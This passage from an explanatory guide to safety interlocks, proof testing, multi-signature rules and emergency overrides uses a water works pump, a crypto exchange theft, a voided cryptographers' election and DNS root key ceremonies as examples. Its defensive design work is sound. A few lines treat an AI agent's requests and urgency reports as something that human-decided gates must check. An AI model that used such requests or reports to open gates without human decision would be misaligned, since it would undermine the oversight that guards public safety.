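Splitting the key also made the theft harder to stop. The thieves had used the signing service to give their own program partial control over one wallet. Suspending withdrawals didn't cancel that permission, and Mynavi News explains that nobody had a single key that could revoke it immediately. Binance had to use a special procedure to remove the permission, which it did at 00:10 GMT, about four hours after the first transfers. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the thieves were still taking money nearly four hours after they began.

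The works' first dependency table would have missed this cause, since its columns cover what a gate is made of and who looks after it. The table needs two more columns, one for the programs that can request that a gate open and one for the source of the facts each gate relies on. The agent's interface would appear in the first, in the rows for the signature, the route and the code, which is acceptable as long as a person or a separate record decides each request. The chlorine sensor would appear in the second, in every row where someone decides whether the dose is needed.

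## Keeping the gates working: tests, lost keys and emergency overrides

A dependency table describes the gates as they were when somebody last checked, and one of them may have stopped blocking since then. Suppose the contacts of the key switch at the water works weld together in the "on" position. The pump still stays off between doses, because the other gates block it, and it still starts when the technician turns the key for a genuine dose. The staff therefore go on believing they have four working gates when they have only three.

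Genuine doses show only that a gate can open, so they never reveal this kind of fault. With more gates, the fault can go unnoticed for longer, and a second gate may fail before anyone finds the fault in the first.

Refused commands can reveal a fault in an earlier gate without a deliberate test. If the controller discards a forged command when no permit was open, the firewall has let through something it should have stopped. Each gate should log what it refuses, and somebody should find out how each refused command got that far.

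### How often to test

A *proof test* is a periodic test that finds a gate which has silently stopped blocking. Suppose a gate sticks open at a rate of 0.1 a year, or about once in ten years. A fault can start at any time between two tests, so on average it lasts for half the interval before a test finds it. The gate is then open for an average share of the time of about

λT ÷ 2

where λ (lambda) is the yearly rate of failure and T is the interval between tests in years. With yearly tests this is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5%. With monthly tests it is about 0.4%. The formula is an approximation that works while λT is small.

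When there are two such gates, the timing of their tests affects how often both are stuck at once. If the works tests both on the same day each year, the chance that each has stuck is λt at t years after a test, so the chance that both have is λ²t². The average over the year is λ² ÷ 3, or about 0.33%. Multiplying the two gates' 5% averages would give 0.25%, which is too low because both gates are least reliable in the same weeks.

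If the tests are six months apart, one gate has always been tested more recently than the other. The average chance that both are open falls to about 0.21%, and the peak falls from 1% to 0.5%. The effect is larger with four gates. Testing one each quarter leaves all four open about 3 millionths of the time, compared with 20 millionths when they are all tested on the same day. These figures assume that the gates fail independently, so a common-cause failure could make the true figures much higher.

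Testing the gates on different days, with different technicians, also makes it less likely that one person's mistake will affect them all. A technician who has misunderstood the procedure may make the same mistake on every gate tested in one afternoon.

No test finds every fault. *Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) uses *coverage* for the fraction of faults a technique can detect. Suppose a test of the key switch finds 90% of the ways it can stick open. It misses the rest, perhaps because the contacts weld only when hot and the technician always tests them cold. Those faults build up until the works replaces the switch, after ten years in this example.

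| Interval between tests | Share of time open if the test finds every fault | Share of time open if it finds 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% | 9.5% |
| One month | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| One week | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Running the incomplete test weekly instead of monthly gains almost nothing. The works would do better to improve the test, for instance by running it right after a long dose, or to replace the switch more often.

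Testing can also introduce faults. If one test in 200 ends with a wire left across the contacts, and nobody notices until the next test, the switch is bypassed an additional 0.5% of the time, regardless of how often it is tested. A second person should therefore inspect the switch after each test.

### Withholding one condition at a time

The works can reuse its test of the finished equipment for its proof tests, withholding one condition at a time and using plain water instead of the chlorine.

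| Condition withheld | What the tester tries | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | An order with one signature, then an order that one person has signed twice | The controller rejects both orders |
| Network route | A valid command with no permit, then one sent a minute after the permit expires | Neither command reaches the controller |
| Key switch | A complete, valid command with the key off | The starter closes, but there is no voltage at the motor |
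| Authentication code | A command with one digit of its code changed, then a code recorded the day before | The controller rejects both commands |

Before and after these attempts, the tester supplies all four conditions and checks that the pump runs. Otherwise, a blown fuse would make every gate appear to work. The tester should also read the logs to confirm which gate stopped each attempt, because the controller might reject the one-signature order for a wrong serial number, which would leave the signature check untested.

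The works should use its real signers for the tests. If the controller accepted a permanent set of test keys, anyone who found them could use them to bypass the signers. The test also removes three of the four gates, so an intruder would need to defeat only the last one while it was running, which is another reason to disconnect the chlorine first.

Other tests confirm that each gate fails closed. The tester cuts and restores the gate's power, then disconnects and reconnects its network cable. Some network filters contain a relay that joins their two ports when the power fails, so that the network keeps running. A firewall with this feature stops protecting the pump when it loses power. The works should also cut the permit server's power while a permit is open, because a firewall that waits for a "close" message from the server would then leave the route open.

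Too much network traffic can disable a gate as effectively as a cut cable. For equipment on the space station's network, NASA requires analysis and tests to show that neither losing the network nor abnormally heavy traffic weakens hazard controls. At the works, the tester could flood the controller with meaningless messages during a dose and check that it still stops the pump on time.

### Monitors between tests

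A monitor shows the state of a gate continuously, so the works can find a fault without waiting for the next test. If someone checks a reliable monitor of the key switch once a day, a welded contact goes unnoticed for half a day on average, and the switch is unable to block the action about 0.014% of the time.

If the crew, ground controllers or a computer can remove the three inhibits on a catastrophic function by command, NASA requires monitoring of two of them. When two inhibits are confirmed in place, one more failure can't activate the function. Checking them once per orbit, or about every 90 minutes, is enough if the harm would take longer than that to occur. Faster hazards need immediate alarms, but NASA prefers designs that stay safe without them.

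NASA allows other evidence in place of monitoring for inhibits that only a hardware fault could remove. One option is a fourth inhibit that cuts the power upstream of the other three and their control circuits. The works could do the same in the dry season by padlocking the power supply to the large pump's cabinet in the off position.

NASA also warns that a monitor can defeat the inhibit it monitors. For example, a small lamp connected across the contacts of the key switch would glow when the switch is open, because a little current would flow through the lamp. If the lamp failed as a short circuit, the full current could bypass the switch. NASA's remedy is to limit the current that can pass through the monitor. A software monitor has the same weakness if it logs in to the permit server with an administrator's password just to read its status, because an intruder who took over the monitor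 could then open the route.

Another danger is a false reading. Many switches have a small extra contact that indicates the handle's position. If the main contacts have welded, the handle still turns and the extra contact still indicates "off". NASA advises taking the reading as directly as possible from the device itself. If the key switch is ahead of the pump's cabinet, a voltage detector on the cabinet side would reveal the weld, because voltage would remain there with the key off.

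The monitors also need testing. NASA requires the tests to show that the indicator gives the true state, that it changes when the monitor fails or loses its input, and that the monitor's own power doesn't affect the inhibit. A green "safe" lamp that stays green after someone cuts its wire fails the second requirement.

NASA also has crews check the inhibits before a hazardous procedure. The equivalent at the works is to confirm that the other gates are closed before opening one. But monitors can't replace proof tests. A firewall may show the route as closed while a mistake in its rules lets some commands through, and only a test command would reveal the mistake.

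### How many holders, and how many spares

Tests keep gates from failing open, but the works also has to keep them from failing closed too often. For the signature, this depends mainly on k and n, where any k of the n signing shares are enough to sign. Suppose each share has a 5% chance of being stolen and each holder has a 5% chance of being unavailable when the works needs a signature, all independently. A thief needs k shares, and the works can't sign if more than n − k holders are unavailable.

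| Rule | Chance that a thief has enough shares | Chance that a legitimate order is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.00725 | 0.00725 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.000125 | 0.143 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.0140 | 0.00048 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00116 | 0.00116 |

For 2 of 3, the chance of a successful theft is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, which covers the three ways of stealing exactly two shares and the one way of stealing all three. For 3 of 3, the chance of a blocked order is 1 − 0.95³, because a single absence blocks it.

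Compared with 2 of 3, the 3 of 3 rule makes theft 58 times less likely and blocked orders about 20 times more likely. If the works orders a high dose twenty times a year, 3 of 3 would block about three orders a year on average, and 2 of 3 about one every seven years. Staff who lose three doses a year will look for a way around the rule, and may find one that is weaker than 2 of 3.

The 3 of 5 rule is better than 2 of 3 in both columns, but it needs two more holders whom the works must train, equip and replace when they leave. Going from 2 of 3 to 2 of 4 makes theft easier, since a thief has more shares to choose from and still needs only two.

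The two columns also measure different things, because a thief can keep a stolen share until the works renews the keys, while an absent holder usually comes back. Absences also tend to coincide. The storm that muddies the river may flood the roads and bring down the phone lines, leaving two holders out of reach on the night the works needs them. A practical method is to set k higher than the number of holders that one bribe, employer or faulty device could plausibly compromise, then add as many spare holders as could be out of reach on the same night.

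Spare signers help little if other gates are unavailable more often. Suppose the permit server, the technician and the sealed module are each unavailable 2% of the time. About 6.6% of high doses would be blocked, and the 2-of-3 signature would account for less than one percentage point of that. Training a second technician would help more than adding a fourth signer. A second sealed module would also help, but it would give thieves another copy of the pump's key to target.

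Under a k of n rule, a lost share can go unnoticed, just as a gate that has stuck open can when other gates still work. If the supervisor and the chemist sign every order, the engineer's device could be broken for a year without anyone noticing. The works would then have a 2 of 2 rule in practice, and would find out only when the chemist was ill and no order could be approved. Each holder should therefore sign a test message every month, in a format that the controller can't accept as an order.

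### The election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a society of cryptographers, held its 2025 election on Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. Three trustees each held part of the key, and a 3 of 3 rule meant that decrypting the result required every part. According to IACR (2025), one trustee irretrievably lost their private key in an honest mistake, so nobody could obtain the final tally. The association voided the election and started again, with voting from 21 November to 20 December.

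The rule was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to read individual votes or decide the outcome. For the new election, IACR adopted a 2-of-3 rule and a written procedure for trustees. One lost key can no longer void the result, but two dishonest trustees could now decrypt ballots.

The trustees were members of the association's election committee, and their expertise in cryptography did not prevent the loss. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had already observed that human trustees in elections rarely have a clear understanding of their responsibilities. A written procedure addresses that problem more directly than a new threshold. It could include a trial decryption before voting opens, which would reveal any key lost by then.

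IACR could ask its members to vote again, but if the same rule had guarded a cryptocurrency wallet, losing one key would have meant losing the money. Whoever chooses k and n should therefore give the harm of never being able to act as much weight as the harm of misuse.

### The jammed safe

In 2020 a problem with a lock delayed the signing of keys that the whole internet uses, but it did almost no harm. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names, such as those of websites, into network addresses. Computers verify the translations through a chain of signatures that starts from one *root key*. IANA administers this key and keeps it in hardware modules at two sites, in California and Virginia. About every three months, staff and volunteers meet at one of the sites for a ceremony to sign the keys for a later quarter. The volunteers come from around the world and hold smart cards, and a module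 needs at least three of seven cards to work.

The ceremony planned for 12 February 2020 in California was to sign keys for April to June. The day before, staff were replacing the locks on the safes with a newer model. One replacement went smoothly, but the other safe wouldn't open. Its lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt didn't move (Davies, *Root KSK Management in 2020*, 2020). Davies, who runs IANA's services, announced in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that the ceremony would be delayed, for the first time in the ten years of ceremonies.

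A locksmith drilled into the safe for about 20 hours over two days, triggering some of the lock's anti-tampering defences. The people in the room couldn't see inside the safe, so they had to work out what had broken, after first considering whether someone had misdialled the combination. One of the card holders recalls in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that the organisers found three card holders who could stay for the extra days. With fewer, the ceremony would have had to wait until card holders could make another trip. It began at 5 p.m. local time on Saturday 15 February, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020).

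Internet users noticed nothing, because the new keys weren't due for use until April. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) stated that the fault put none of the secure material at risk and would not interrupt the service. It added that the ceremony could move to a complete replica facility in Virginia if necessary. The safe failed closed, which was tolerable because the schedule had slack. A water works can create similar slack by storing several hours' worth of treated water.

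The safe's manufacturer recommended drilling, and APNIC notes that the tools and instructions were readily available, so a burglar could drill the safe too. Davies explains that the design mainly guards against *undetected* access, because IANA can replace the root key if it knows that someone has reached it. Drilling is slow and leaves obvious damage, which also makes it a reasonable model for an emergency override.

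### Emergency overrides

An *emergency override* is a way to carry out an act without meeting all of its usual conditions. IANA needed one only two months later, when the pandemic stopped most of the card holders from travelling. According to Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, the board of ICANN, which is responsible for IANA, published a contingency plan in case too few people could meet. In the worst case, parts of the internet would have stopped working in July.

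The key facilities were designed so that a ceremony could go ahead in a disaster without the minimum number of card holders, but nobody had clearly defined when this should apply. Davies lists the options that staff considered, including postponing the ceremony, moving it to the other site, holding it with fewer than three card holders, and drilling open the boxes that held the cards. The last resort was to leave the root zone, the top level of the DNS, unsigned.

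With the board's approval, four of the seven card holders sent their credentials to four surrogates in Los Angeles. The ceremony took place on the planned date, 23 April, but in California instead of Virginia. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its affiliate. The card holders followed by video and could interrupt, and the public could watch a live broadcast. Staff dropped every task that could wait, such as installing a new hardware module. They signed nine months of keys instead of three so they wouldn't need another ceremony before February 2021, but released the signatures three months at a time as usual.

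Normally, nobody can use the root key unless people from outside the organisation take part. That day, the outsiders could see misuse and object to it, but they could no longer prevent it by withholding a card. The override was acceptable for one announced ceremony with many witnesses, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement.

An override is justified when the harm from not acting would be worse than the added risk of misuse, and nothing safer would work in time. This test is harder to meet at the works than it seems, because even if two signers are out of reach on a night when the river is muddy, the operator may be able to close the river inlet and supply the town from stored water, or warn people to boil their water. The override is for when the tank is nearly empty and those measures aren't enough.

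### An override needs gates too

Every override is another path to the actuator, so it belongs on the fault tree with its own minimal cut sets. Suppose the chance that someone defeats the works' four gates in a year is one in 4,000, as in the earlier estimate. If the works adds a bypass switch in an unlocked office, and the chance of its misuse is one in 100 a year, the total yearly risk rises about fortyfold.

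An intruder can also create the emergency. Someone who can't forge a second signature may be able to jam the signers' phones, which would make the override available. The conditions for using the override should depend on evidence that whoever asks for it can't produce alone. The works shouldn't treat the AI agent's report that a dose is urgent as proof. The works could require the operator to test a water sample by hand and to try the missing signers on two separate phone networks.

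The safest override replaces only the condition that is missing. The works could keep a sealed card in a locked cabinet, with a signing key that counts as the second signature on a single order. The supervisor would still have to sign, and the other three gates would remain in place. The controller could then enforce further limits:

| Limit | At the works | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One dose of up to 3 milligrams per litre for two hours, with no changes to any gate's settings | Limits the harm if the emergency is false |
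| Delay | The pump can't start until 30 minutes after the order | Gives the staff time to cancel |
| Alarm | A siren in the control room and a message to every signer and to head office | Stops anyone from using the card in secret |
| Later review | Someone who took no part compares the order with the water samples within a day | Finds misuse and faults in the usual gates |

The delay has to be longer than people need to respond and shorter than the time before harm occurs. With five hours of treated water in the tank, the works can wait thirty minutes. If the tank holds only twenty minutes' worth, the water would run out before the delay ended, and the better remedy is a larger tank. The siren should run on its own wire, because an intruder who has cut off the signers' phones can probably block messages too.

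A review is of little use if it can't identify who acted. If the whole shift knew the password, the log would show only that somebody used the override. Requiring the supervisor's own signature as well would show who it was. After each use, the works should cancel the card's key and seal a new card in the cabinet.

People easily forget to cancel emergency access once the emergency is over. This happened at the Ronin bridge, where thieves used a leftover signing permission. An expiry built into the controller ends the access without anyone having to remember. If Blair's account of the Minuteman missiles is right, their code of eight zeros amounted to an override that was always on.

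Overrides also need proof tests, because the card may have stopped working or the person with the cabinet key may have left. Once a year, with the chlorine disconnected, the staff should use the card, check that the siren sounds, cancel the order during the delay, and try to exceed the override's limits. Davies recommends working out in advance which conditions would trigger each emergency measure, which is easier to do calmly at a drill than during an emergency.

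If staff use the emergency card every month, the usual rule doesn't suit the work. Adding a signer to the night shift would be safer than treating routine actions as emergencies.

### Stopping quickly without starting by mistake

Many apparent needs for an override come from gating the wrong action. People may need to stop the large pump within seconds, but they never need to start it that fast. Starting it is a "must not work" function, so it requires every condition to be met at once, while any one of several buttons should be enough to stop it.

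The stop circuit should also not depend on working electronics. In a common design, a small current runs through all the stop buttons in series and holds the starter closed. Pressing any button interrupts the current, which opens the starter and stops the pump. A broken wire also stops the pump, so the fault gets noticed. Releasing the button must not restart the pump. The works should require a new order, because the old one may be why someone pressed the button.

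"Stop" and "start" should be separate commands. If one command toggled the pump on and off, two people who both tried to stop it would start it again. Permission to stop the pump should also include no other powers. A "pump control" password given to the night guard for stopping the pump might also let the guard start it.

Stopping the large pump is safe because the small one keeps dosing. A button that stopped both would send untreated water to the town unless it also closed the outlet. Closing the outlet would cut off the supply once the tank ran dry, which could affect a hospital or a fire crew. Shutting down the whole plant should therefore be a separate procedure with its own confirmation.

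A good stop button doesn't reduce the number of gates that starting requires. Hodson and colleagues note that a crewed spacecraft can't count an emergency system, such as one that carries the crew away from a failing rocket, toward its requirements for tolerating failures. They also find that some designers consider only the loss of a function and overlook the more dangerous case in which it starts by itself. At the works, a stop button helps only if somebody notices the overdose in time, so it doesn't count as one of the three gates that a catastrophic act needs.

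Stop buttons can also fail without anyone noticing, for example if the contacts weld, because people seldom press them. The formula for a gate that sticks open applies to them. A button that fails once in ten years and is tested once a year is out of order about 5% of the time. The technician can test one in a few seconds at the end of a normal dose by using it to stop the pump before the controller does, with a different button each time.
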